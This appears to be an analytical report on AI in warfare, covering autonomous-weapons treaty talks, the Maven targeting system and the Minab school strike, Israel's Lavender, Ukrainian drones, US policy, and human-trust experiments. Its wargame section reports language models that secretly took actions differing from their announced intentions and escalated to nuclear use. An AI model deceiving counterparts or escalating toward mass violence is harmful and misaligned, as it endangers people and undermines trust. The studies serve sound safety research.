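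The experts will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument, and governments will decide afterwards whether it is binding. The Swiss chairman's government called this a "significant step forward." Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also called it an achievement but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The article describes 2026 as Guterres's deadline for launching negotiations, but in 2023 he had asked governments to finish them by then, so even Nakamitsu's concession is generous.

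The consensus rule alone doesn't explain the failure, because the laser ban passed under the same rule. The major powers had decided in 1995 that they could do without laser weapons of that kind, but in 2026 at least two of them had decided that they might need the weapon under discussion.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate one outside the CCW, as opponents of mines did in 1997 after the CCW had agreed only on partial restrictions. Many countries would probably keep such a treaty, but the leading makers of autonomous weapons would probably ignore it. The mine ban suggests that the treaty would still have some value, at least until a member feels threatened.

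The ICRC's own paper makes a prediction much like Li's, saying it is "no longer a question of whether autonomous weapons will be used" and asking how to regulate them. In August, the ICRC and the UN said that a race toward greater autonomy was "already well underway," according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. Their prediction is bolder than Li's because it covers autonomous weapons and not just AI, and they treat it as a reason to regulate quickly.

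### What follows from "war will use AI"

Hardly anyone would openly say that something is acceptable because it is inevitable. Armies have looted throughout history and will probably loot again, but nobody concludes that looting is permissible or that locksmiths should help soldiers break in.

People who think engineers should help anyway usually argue that refusing changes only who builds the weapon. If one engineer turns down the job, the company hires the next applicant, and the same software reaches the same army a few weeks later. The argument assumes that the software does the same amount of harm whether or not she takes the job, so refusing would protect only her conscience.

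H₁ and H₂ are sometimes equal, but not always. If few people can do the work, her refusal may delay the program or make it worse, and a worse program might lead to fewer strikes or less accurate ones. If her replacement is careless, H₂ could be larger than H₁, and she would do more good by staying. The comparison depends on facts about each project that the slogan "someone else will do it" leaves out.

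Many refusals might make a difference even where one would not. The philosopher Jonathan Glover imagined a hundred bandits raiding a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit steals a whole bowl, he has left someone hungry. If each takes a single bean from every bowl, the villagers go just as hungry, but each bandit can say that nobody would notice the beans he took. Glover concluded that small contributions to a large harm still count. An engineer who writes one module of a targeting system is in a similar position, though it helps her case if she has good reason to think the system will do more good than harm.

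In 1973 Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, who is offered a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man who will pursue the research with much more zeal. Judged only by consequences, George should take the job. Williams objected that each of us is specially responsible for what we ourselves do, and that a person who must drop his deepest commitments whenever the expected consequences change hardly has any. Li's 2018 statement about her own principles makes most sense on a view like this. A strict consequentialist will still say that George should take the job and work slowly.

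The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, and he left in December 1944 after learning that the Germans had given up. His colleagues tested the bomb without him seven months later, and his leaving did not affect whether the first bombs were dropped. The argument about replacement was correct for that weapon. Rotblat then spent half a century in the movement against nuclear arms, and in 1957 he helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met to discuss disarmament. Tannenwald gives that movement as one of the reasons no one has dropped an atomic bomb since 1945.

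## How armed forces use AI now

By September 2026, two months before *Fortune* published Li's remarks, more than 100,000 people in the US military were using Maven, the program Google had stopped working on in 2019. That number had doubled since January, largely because of a war with Iran. Several armies use AI to find targets, and some attack drones steer themselves for the last part of the flight. Drones that choose their own targets are much rarer, and the evidence for them is weaker.

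### Maven after Google

The name Maven now covers two kinds of software. Recognition programs from several companies mark objects in pictures, as Google's did. Palantir's Maven Smart System puts their results on a map with other intelligence and helps officers turn an object on the map into a target. In news reports, "Maven" usually refers to Palantir's system.

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite images for the military, took over much of the recognition work in 2023. Some of its officials were still working on Maven when congressional auditors studied how the government buys AI, according to Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*.

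In May 2024 Palantir won a five-year contract to extend its system to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in regions such as the Middle East (Albon 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). The contract was worth up to $480 million, and in 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling to more than $1 billion, over sixty times the $15 million that Google's sales team had expected from its share of Project Maven.

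The system is also becoming permanent. In March 2026, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make it a program of record, with a regular place in the budget, by the end of September. Vincent (2026) reported in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* that the Marine Corps expanded its licenses on October 1. NATO bought a version in 2025, and Poland signed a contract for one in November 2026, according to Adamowski (2026) in *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*.

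The figure of 100,000 users comes from James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official (quoted in Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). It doesn't show how many people pick targets, because Maven now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). A clerk who checks how many spare engines are in Kuwait may count as a user. Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). Analysts at CSIS say Maven was good at intelligence and targeting from the start but can't plan missions or direct thousands of drones at once.

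### From camera to strike

Suppose a truck with rockets on the back is parked under some trees. An attack on it with a system like Maven would go roughly like this:

1. Drones, satellites, radars and radio listening posts send in what they pick up.
2. A neural network searches the pictures and draws a box around anything that resembles a kind of object it has learned, with a confidence score.
3. Tracking software links the boxes from one frame to the next, so that the truck stays a single object on the map when it moves. Other software checks whether, say, a military radio signal came from the same spot.
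4. The truck appears on a list of suggested targets with its coordinates. The software can rank the list and propose an aircraft or launcher for each attack.
5. An analyst examines the pictures and the other evidence. Officers, often with a lawyer, consider who else is nearby and whether the site is on a list of protected places such as hospitals. A commander approves the strike or refuses.
6. A crew fires, and the sensors show what it hit.

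Maven is a decision-support system and not an autonomous weapon because a commander decides in step 5, no matter how much of the earlier work the software does.

Most of the public figures on Maven's speed come from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which tested it in exercises for several years. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that a user there could sign off on 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it. That leaves 45 seconds for each target instead of two minutes. The same year, Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported that about 20 people with Maven could match a targeting cell that had needed some 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This comparison overstates Maven's effect a little, because computers and communications in general also improved a great deal in those twenty years.

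According to Bloomberg, though, Maven was less accurate than the corps's soldiers. They correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven, or less than 30 percent in snow. Recognition software has improved since 2024, so these figures are a poor guide to Maven's accuracy today, but the Pentagon doesn't seem to have published newer ones. The figures also don't include how often Maven mistakes something harmless for a tank, which is needed to judge how far to trust its suggestions.

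### False alarms

In this example, which uses invented numbers, drones film 10,000 objects, of which 100 are real targets. The software finds 95 percent of the real targets and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other objects.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 real targets | 95 | 5 |
| 9,900 other objects | 198 | 9,702 |

The software flags 293 objects, and only 95 of them, or 32 percent, are real targets. The false alarms outnumber the real targets because there are so many more harmless objects to be wrong about. In general, the share of flags that are right is

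rd / (rd + (1 − r)f),

where r is the share of objects that are real targets, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. Here that is 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.0198), or 0.32.

The reviewer therefore has to reject two flags out of three. Suppose she is good at this and rejects 90 percent of the false alarms, while mistakenly rejecting 10 percent of the real targets. She would approve about 86 real targets and 20 false ones, so almost one approved strike in five would be a mistake. To reduce that to one in twenty without rejecting any real targets, she would have to reject 193 of the 198 false alarms. At 45 seconds per flag, the review would take more than three and a half hours. Laboratory experiments have also found that people tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it.

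Her job also gets harder as a war goes on. If the enemy has lost or hidden most of its equipment and only 10 of the 10,000 objects are real targets, the same software, with the same error rates, produces about 10 correct flags and 200 false ones. An officer who learned to trust its flags in the first week of the war would be badly misled by them four weeks later.

A second, independent source of evidence can help a lot. If a radio sensor with the same error rates also has to flag an object, about 90 real targets and 4 false ones remain. But this works only if the two sources make different mistakes, which they won't if both rely on the same outdated record of what a building is used for.

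### The 2026 Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, in a campaign the Pentagon called Epic Fury. Stanley said Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, Harper reported. That is an average of 342 a day, or about one every four minutes. Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, reported strikes on more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

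Stanley, whose job is to promote the system, called the results "magic on the battlefield," but "helped" could mean almost anything. Air bases and missile factories don't move, so many of the targets had probably been on American lists for years, and for those Maven may have done little more than store the coordinates and match them with aircraft. US-led forces also carried out roughly 40,000 strikes in six weeks of the 1991 Gulf War. Several of those strikes could hit the same target, so the two totals aren't comparable, but armies could clearly bomb at this pace before AI, though they needed far more people to do it.

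The worst known mistake came on the first day, when two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and said there were grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). At least 123 of the dead were children. The school stood next to an Iranian Revolutionary Guards naval base, and its building had once been part of the base.

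In September, Bloomberg published an investigation based on interviews with officials involved in an internal Pentagon review. According to Erfan's (2026) summary, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, the officials blamed the strike on flawed intelligence, old satellite pictures, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. The headline goes too far, because the Pentagon hasn't released the review and AI is only one of the causes the officials named.

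Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target. Given the officials' other complaints, the software probably passed on an old record that listed the site as military. It is less likely that a neural network misclassified an image of the school as a barracks. Better image recognition wouldn't correct an old record, and mistakes of this kind are much older than AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, by the US account because intelligence officers had used outdated maps to locate a Yugoslav arms agency.

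At Minab, AI may have reduced the time people spent checking. Erfan writes that the military relied on the system for work that used to take analysts hours, and that the Pentagon had gutted the office that worked to protect civilians. With a few more hours, an analyst might have found out that the building was now a school, or might have trusted the same record.

The US military hasn't officially acknowledged responsibility for the Iran school strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul*, and President Trump at first blamed Iran. The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members who took part, but it delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which cited CNN.

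Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said during the war that people always make the final decision on what to shoot. David Petraeus, a retired general who once held Cooper's job, said in October that he believed a person had made the final call at Minab. He is probably right, though he wasn't there. But that would be little comfort, because an officer who approves a strike on a school when her screen shows a naval base can stop it but doesn't understand what she is approving.

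Central Command has since tightened its procedures and begun using more AI to verify intelligence, The Yeshiva World reported. A program could compare every building on a target list with recent pictures and public maps overnight, which no team of analysts could do for thousands of sites. It would need sources other than the ones used to produce the list.

### Israel's software in Gaza

The best-known account of AI in Gaza comes from the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who wrote two articles for *+972 Magazine* and Local Call in 2023 and 2024. Abraham described a system called the Gospel, which suggested buildings to bomb, and another called Lavender, which scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people.

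According to these officers, the army checked a sample of several hundred names early in the war and found that about 90 percent were right. It then let officers use the list with little further checking. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to make sure the target was a man.

The 90 percent is the share of flags that were right, so Lavender's flags would have been right far more often than those of the invented software above, which were right 32 percent of the time. But if the sample was typical, some 3,700 of the 37,000 were not militants. Checking whether the target was a man would have caught few of them, since a civilian who shared a fighter's name or had a fighter's old phone would usually be a man too. The officers also said that the army often bombed marked men at home and accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians to kill one junior militant. People set that limit,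 and strikes within it would have killed many families even if every name on the list had been correct.

The Israeli military disputes much of this. It says it doesn't use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is only a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. It denies having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. Part of the disagreement is about words, because a database that combines signs of membership into a score can be called either a reference tool or an identification system. The dispute over 20-second checks is factual, and outsiders could settle it only with the army's own logs.

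In April 2025 *The New York Times* reported another use, citing Israeli and American officials. Israeli engineers had used AI to improve an audio tool to help find Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander, from his phone calls. The air force killed him in October 2023, in an attack that also killed more than 125 civilians, according to the monitoring group Airwars. The tool seems to have found roughly the right place, and people decided to bomb a crowded neighborhood.

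### Drones in Ukraine

In Ukraine, AI often runs on the weapon itself. Drones now carry out about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides, according to CSIS. Most are remote-controlled. One small attack drone may need a crew of three to six, including a pilot, someone who watches the sensors, an engineer who prepares the explosives and a commander who orders the attack.

The radio link is a piloted drone's weak point. Jammers near a valuable target can cut it, and so can a hill when the drone drops low for the final dive. Many drones therefore carry a small computer that can finish the attack. The pilot flies to within a few hundred meters, sees a tank on the video and puts a box around it. Software on the drone then finds the same patch of pixels in each new frame and steers to keep it centered, even if the link fails.

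Kateryna Bondar, a co-author of the CSIS paper, estimated in an earlier report, from March 2025, that such guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. Such figures come mainly from people who build and fly these drones. They know the subject best, but some of them also sell the equipment. The purchases are easier to confirm. In July 2025, the drone software company Auterion announced that it would send Ukraine 33,000 guidance kits, paid for by the Pentagon.

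Both armies also avoid jamming without AI, by flying drones that trail a glass fiber as thin as fishing line. The fiber carries the video and can't be jammed. Some drones with onboard computers would therefore have reached their targets without them if they had used a cable.

Unlike these drones, Russia's V2U can apparently choose what to attack. Ukraine's military intelligence service, which examined captured examples in 2025, said that the V2U navigates by comparing the ground with stored pictures and can search for and select targets on its own. The service had a reason to stress this, since it was trying to show how Western chips end up in Russian weapons. CSIS calls the V2U fully autonomous and says that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems." But in the same paper, CSIS says that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", though Russia has come closest. The V2U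 may find its own targets well enough in an open field and still fail in more difficult conditions. None of the published evidence shows how often it has attacked something its operators didn't intend.

Ukraine also has a system comparable to Maven, called Delta. It began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in the Donbas. It now combines drone video, satellite images, acoustic sensors and reports that civilians send through a chatbot, and uses AI to analyze some of the video. The US Army secretary, Dan Driscoll, told senators that Delta connects every Ukrainian drone, sensor and weapon in a single network, which the American army can't yet do.

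The danger that reviewers will trust software too readily is also familiar in Ukraine. A Ukrainian drone developer said the Minab school strike had exposed a known hazard of semi-autonomous warfare (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*).

### The US rule in December 2026

As far as is publicly known, the American rule on autonomy in weapons is still the version of Directive 3000.09 that took effect on January 25, 2023. President Trump's June memorandum set a deadline for updating it that passed on September 3, but the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version. The memorandum revoked some of the Biden administration's restrictions on AI in national security, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims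 to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, described the revision it ordered as sweeping. The next directive could therefore be looser.

The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), aims to make failures less likely and less harmful. Developers must test a weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to interfere with it. The weapon must keep its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for instructions. The senior review takes place before development and again before the armed forces receive the weapon. The deputy secretary of defense can waive that review when the military need is urgent.

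Supervised ship guns such as the Phalanx don't need the review, and neither do cyber weapons, as CSIS noted. The largest exemption covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected. A Ukrainian drone that finishes its dive after the pilot has marked a tank would be exempt, but a drone like the V2U, as Ukrainian intelligence describes it, would need approval.

Maven is usually considered outside the rule because it isn't a weapon. CSIS argues that the directive should cover targeting software too, since its definition depends on who or what selects and engages a target, regardless of the system's physical form. This is a good argument about future systems that might assign targets and launch drones by themselves, but it would make less difference to Maven today. As long as an officer approves each strike, even in 45 seconds, Maven doesn't engage anything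 on its own.

The directive is weakest in its requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment," a phrase that has never been clearly defined, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out. The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to make it more specific in its June draft of the annual defense bill. The draft would require that operators be able to supervise a system, interrupt it and take manual control, and that the system record how it selected its targets. It would also write the review process into law and bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. But it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, and it sets no minimum time for a person to examine a target.

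The Pentagon is preparing to buy autonomous weapons in much larger numbers. Its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group started in late 2025 with $225 million, and the budget request for 2027 was about $54 billion. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command at the end of September. Two months later, an internal memo set deadlines for organizing it, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

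### What outsiders can't check

Nobody outside the government knows which American weapons have gone through the senior review. Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). A short list of approvals could mean that the rule stops bad weapons, or that developers avoid it by designing weapons that leave one decision to a person.

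For an October 2026 report, Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six officials had identified risks in using their systems in the field, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the systems after deployment. The Pentagon's office for responsible AI had filled 3 of its 10 positions. Ten projects are too few to represent 300, and identifying risks partly shows that the teams looked for them. Still, it is hard to excuse not knowing whether anyone will monitor a targeting system after deployment.

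Even full access to Maven's records wouldn't show whether AI has made these wars more or less deadly for civilians, because nobody can observe the same war fought without it. Faster targeting might let an air force hit a launcher before it fires at a city, or it might just let the air force bomb more buildings. To find out which happened, an investigator would have to compare similar targets that officers approved with and without the software, and learn afterwards who was in each building. Armed forces have some of that information. The Senate draft would require the Pentagon to keep a central record of failures and near misses, which would help a little, though the public might never see it.

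## Experiments on human control and AI judgment in war

When Li told Isaacson that people sometimes need to control AI so that it doesn't hurt anyone unnecessarily, she assumed that they can. Military crews have failed at this both by relying too much on automated systems and by rejecting correct information from them. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes two accidents in 2003 that killed three people partly to a Patriot missile system that misidentified friendly aircraft and crews who relied on its automatic settings out of habit. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's computer had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this.

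The Patriot crews showed automation bias, while the Vincennes crew showed algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good reason to follow it.

### Friend or enemy?

Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to use an airplane's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's.

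1. They practiced on five pictures with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right.
2. In each of ten test rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify a plane whose features the researchers had partly or completely hidden.
3. A supposed teammate then recommended an answer. The instructions presented this adviser as an AI or a human analyst, and as extensively tested or still in training. The advice was right or wrong at random. That makes eight conditions, and in a ninth no advice came.
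4. Participants who got advice could keep their answer or change it.

They changed it 23 percent of the time. The most persuasive adviser was a well-trained human, but when the adviser was still in training, people preferred the AI.

The researchers also scored people on their knowledge of AI, their familiarity with it and whether they had used it. According to their statistical model, people with the lowest scores changed their answers 20 percent of the time after AI advice. This rose to 25 percent for people with moderate scores and fell to 16 percent for those with the highest scores. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and a lot makes them more careful.

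The evidence for the second half of that claim is thin. In the model, a person's score b, which runs from 0 to 1, changes the log odds of switching by 1.289b − 1.547b². The predicted chance of switching is 16 percent only at b = 1, and nobody scored above 0.9, where it is about 19 percent. So the best-informed people in the sample switched about as often as the least informed.

Most participants were also bad at the task, with an average of 2.65 out of 5 practice pictures right, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to a well-tested adviser, so changing an answer isn't necessarily bias. The experiment shows how readily people take advice when they are unsure, which is a milder failing than ignoring clear evidence.

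### Cadets and trainee officers

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared their results with those of 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the plane against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 percent of the time, and the civilians did so 9 percent of the time. Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8 percent of the time and the civilians about 18 percent, according to a model that adjusts for differences between the groups.

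Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and lessons about AI helped the cadets. Cadets switched their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in training, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. But the cadets were also much better at recognizing planes, getting 77 percent right in practice, compared with 52 percent for the civilians. The model adjusts for this, though five practice pictures are a rough measure of skill. Another difference is that the civilians took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

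The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds, and concludes that aversion is far more common than bias. The 45 percent figure looks inflated. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but their count of 516 seems to include nearly all the easier rounds with AI advice. There were about 524 of these, since 236 cadets played five easier rounds each and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice. If nearly all were counted, a cadet who was right from the start and kept her answer when the AI agreed would count as having rejected its advice.

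Australian researchers Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues ran an experiment closer to combat, reported in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* They showed 81 trainee officers 12 short films each. The trainees controlled a remote gun with a computer mouse and were supposed to shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some films had labels like those recognition software produces, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect.

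The trainees made enough mistakes that help could have improved their decisions. In one series of films, the published coefficients imply that they made the right choice about 93 percent of the time when a stranger carried a rifle, but only 29 percent of the time when the stranger carried a camera, because they usually shot that person too. Dobos and colleagues had warned the trainees that the labels could be wrong, which may be why the trainees ignored them. The experiment also had so few participants that it could have missed a moderate effect.

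The most realistic test was *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which used a close copy of an AI targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. It found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) describes what appears to be the same research. It reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from software, but that more detailed information removed the difference.

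This is good evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically defer to a computer. It doesn't show that they catch its mistakes, because people can trust software less than human analysts and still approve too many bad strikes recommended by either. More information may help an officer judge a target, or it may only reassure her. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which simplistic explanations made misplaced trust more likely.

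Older officers seem to have sensible views about when to trust AI. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at two US war colleges and found that they trusted AI more if it was precise, had a non-lethal purpose and left a person some control. The survey measured attitudes, so it can't show how the same officers would handle a list of targets when tired.

### Why reports from Gaza look different

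These results seem to conflict with the accounts of Israeli officers who said they approved names from Lavender in about 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of such hasty checks were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had decided to accept. But the reports and the experiments could both be right. Participants in the experiments had no orders to treat a program's suggestions as reliable, while an officer whose commander has given her such an order may approve them even if she distrusts the program.

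Participants also had little chance to grow complacent. The airplane test lasted ten rounds, and the advice was wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varies. An officer who has seen 200 correct suggestions in a row may check the next one less carefully than a cadet would.

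Shereshevsky is more worried about the number of targets than about bias. Suppose human analysts find 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system finds 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. Even if officers rejected 90% of the AI's suggestions, they would approve more than 1,800 a year, about eighteen times as many as the analysts could find. The laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but don't require them, and armies have often held back partly because they couldn't find or strike everything. With AI, an army could have skeptical, well-trained officers and still destroy much more of a city than it used to. Shereshevsky says this argument is theoretical, but the experiments can't measure the effect it describes because they test one decision at a time.

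### Payne's nuclear crises

Researchers have also asked how AI would behave if it made the decisions itself. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The seven scenarios included a dispute over resources, a threat to a regime's survival and fear of a first strike.

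On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one without telling the opponent.

In 20 of the 21 games, both sides made nuclear signals, such as putting forces on alert. Using the weapons was less common but still frequent. The table shows how many times out of 14 each model reached a given level, counting both sides when it played itself.

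| Model | Tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

Simulated accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, though it had already chosen extreme actions in both cases. Only Gemini deliberately started an all-out war. Accidents happened in 86 percent of games, so they may also explain some of the tactical use.

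GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight of its appearances with a deadline. A safety test without a deadline could therefore have missed its most dangerous behavior. However, the games with deadlines also had different stories, so Payne can't be sure how much of the difference was due to time pressure.

In roughly 650 decisions, no model chose any of the eight concessions available, even a minimal one. The mildest action they took was to return to the starting position. Payne finds this "somewhat alarming," and it would be alarming in a real adviser. But the game gave the models reasons to fight. It had winners and losers, one leader's profile described him as unpredictable, and in at least one scenario the rising power was told that its opportunity might not come again. Payne did not test human players in the same scenarios,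 so it is unclear whether people would have conceded more.

### The same model in a calmer test

GPT-5.2 was far less violent in a study by CSIS and Scale AI, a company with Pentagon contracts. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend what a state should do in 151 written scenarios. Half were crises with five options: no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. The rest dealt with arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers also varied the country and added sentences that raised the pressure. They asked every question five times, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers.

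Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers about crises, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 percent depending on the model.

Some of the gap between the two studies is a matter of counting. Payne counts whole games, in which a model has many chances to use a weapon, while Jensen and colleagues count single answers. If a model has a probability p of using nuclear weapons on each turn, and the turns are independent, the chance that it does so at least once in n turns is

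P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A model with a 2 percent chance of crossing that line on each turn would have about a 20 percent chance of crossing it at least once in 11 turns, the average length of Payne's deadline games. GPT-5.2 crossed it in all eight of its appearances, so counting by game instead of by decision explains only a small part of the difference. The set-up probably explains most of the rest. In Payne's game the model played a leader who was losing ground to an opponent and remembered earlier betrayals, while in the other study it advised a country once and never saw the consequences.

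That makes it hard to say whether these models have anything like the nuclear taboo. Payne says the taboo didn't restrain the models, while Jensen and colleagues say their results are consistent with it. Both are right about their own tests. But the human taboo is supposed to hold in a crisis, so a model that avoids nuclear weapons only when it isn't under pressure has only a weak taboo.

The answers were also unstable, matching across all five runs on only 43 percent of the crisis questions. On 24 percent, a model's answer was a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. This is partly because the researchers used a setting that lets chance influence each answer. A different setting would make the answers more repeatable, though not necessarily better.

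The country the models advised affected their choices more than added pressure did. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. The gap could reflect prejudice in the training data or real differences in policy. In a sample the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible strategic strike raised the rate significantly for only three models, by 8 percentage points at most. Jensen and colleagues also cite a study by Touchent in which some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English.

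The five fixed options are another limitation. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of crisis questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. They often proposed combining options or attaching conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure.

### What became of the 2024 findings

Both studies build on *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). Rivera and colleagues put five models in charge of invented countries, with eight countries per game, for 14 simulated days. The models could choose among 27 actions, from negotiating to starting a war. All five escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis without nuclear options. The models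 could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers changed with details of the scenario.

The newer studies confirm that models readily make threats and that the same question can produce different answers. They don't support the idea that models always escalate, since Gemini 3.1 Pro chose no escalation in 58 percent of its answers about crises. Escalation also looks less random now, because deadlines and the choice of country affect it in ways testers can look for.

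Escalation may also be easier to reduce than Rivera's results suggested. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) repeated that wargame with two simple changes that didn't involve retraining the models, and escalation fell substantially. This is encouraging for armies that want to use chatbots, but if simple changes can reduce escalation, a careless or hostile user could probably increase it just as easily.

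Nobody has settled whether today's models are more aggressive than human experts. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues compared these models with people, and the models Lamparth tested are long out of date.

### From a game to military software

These findings have little bearing on the recognition software in Maven, which doesn't recommend foreign policy. The wargames are more relevant to language models that summarize intelligence or draft options for a commander, but a military version would have its own instructions, documents and tools, and could behave differently from the models tested.

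Officials in seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A model could still influence such a decision by including a nuclear threat in a list of three options for a tired president. These studies tested people and models separately, so they don't show whether the president's advisers would remove that option.

An adviser could at least ask the model the same question five times, which would often expose an unstable answer. But a consistent answer isn't necessarily safe. In the CSIS study, Gemini was the most consistent model in a crisis and also recommended nuclear use most often.

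## Companies and engineers that refused or accepted military work

There is little sign so far that tech people are endangering the country by withdrawing from national security work, as Isaacson's question to Li assumed they might. When an AI company turned down Pentagon work or set limits on it, the Pentagon found other suppliers. That is also discouraging for people who refuse such work in the hope of keeping AI out of war.

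### Google leaves and returns

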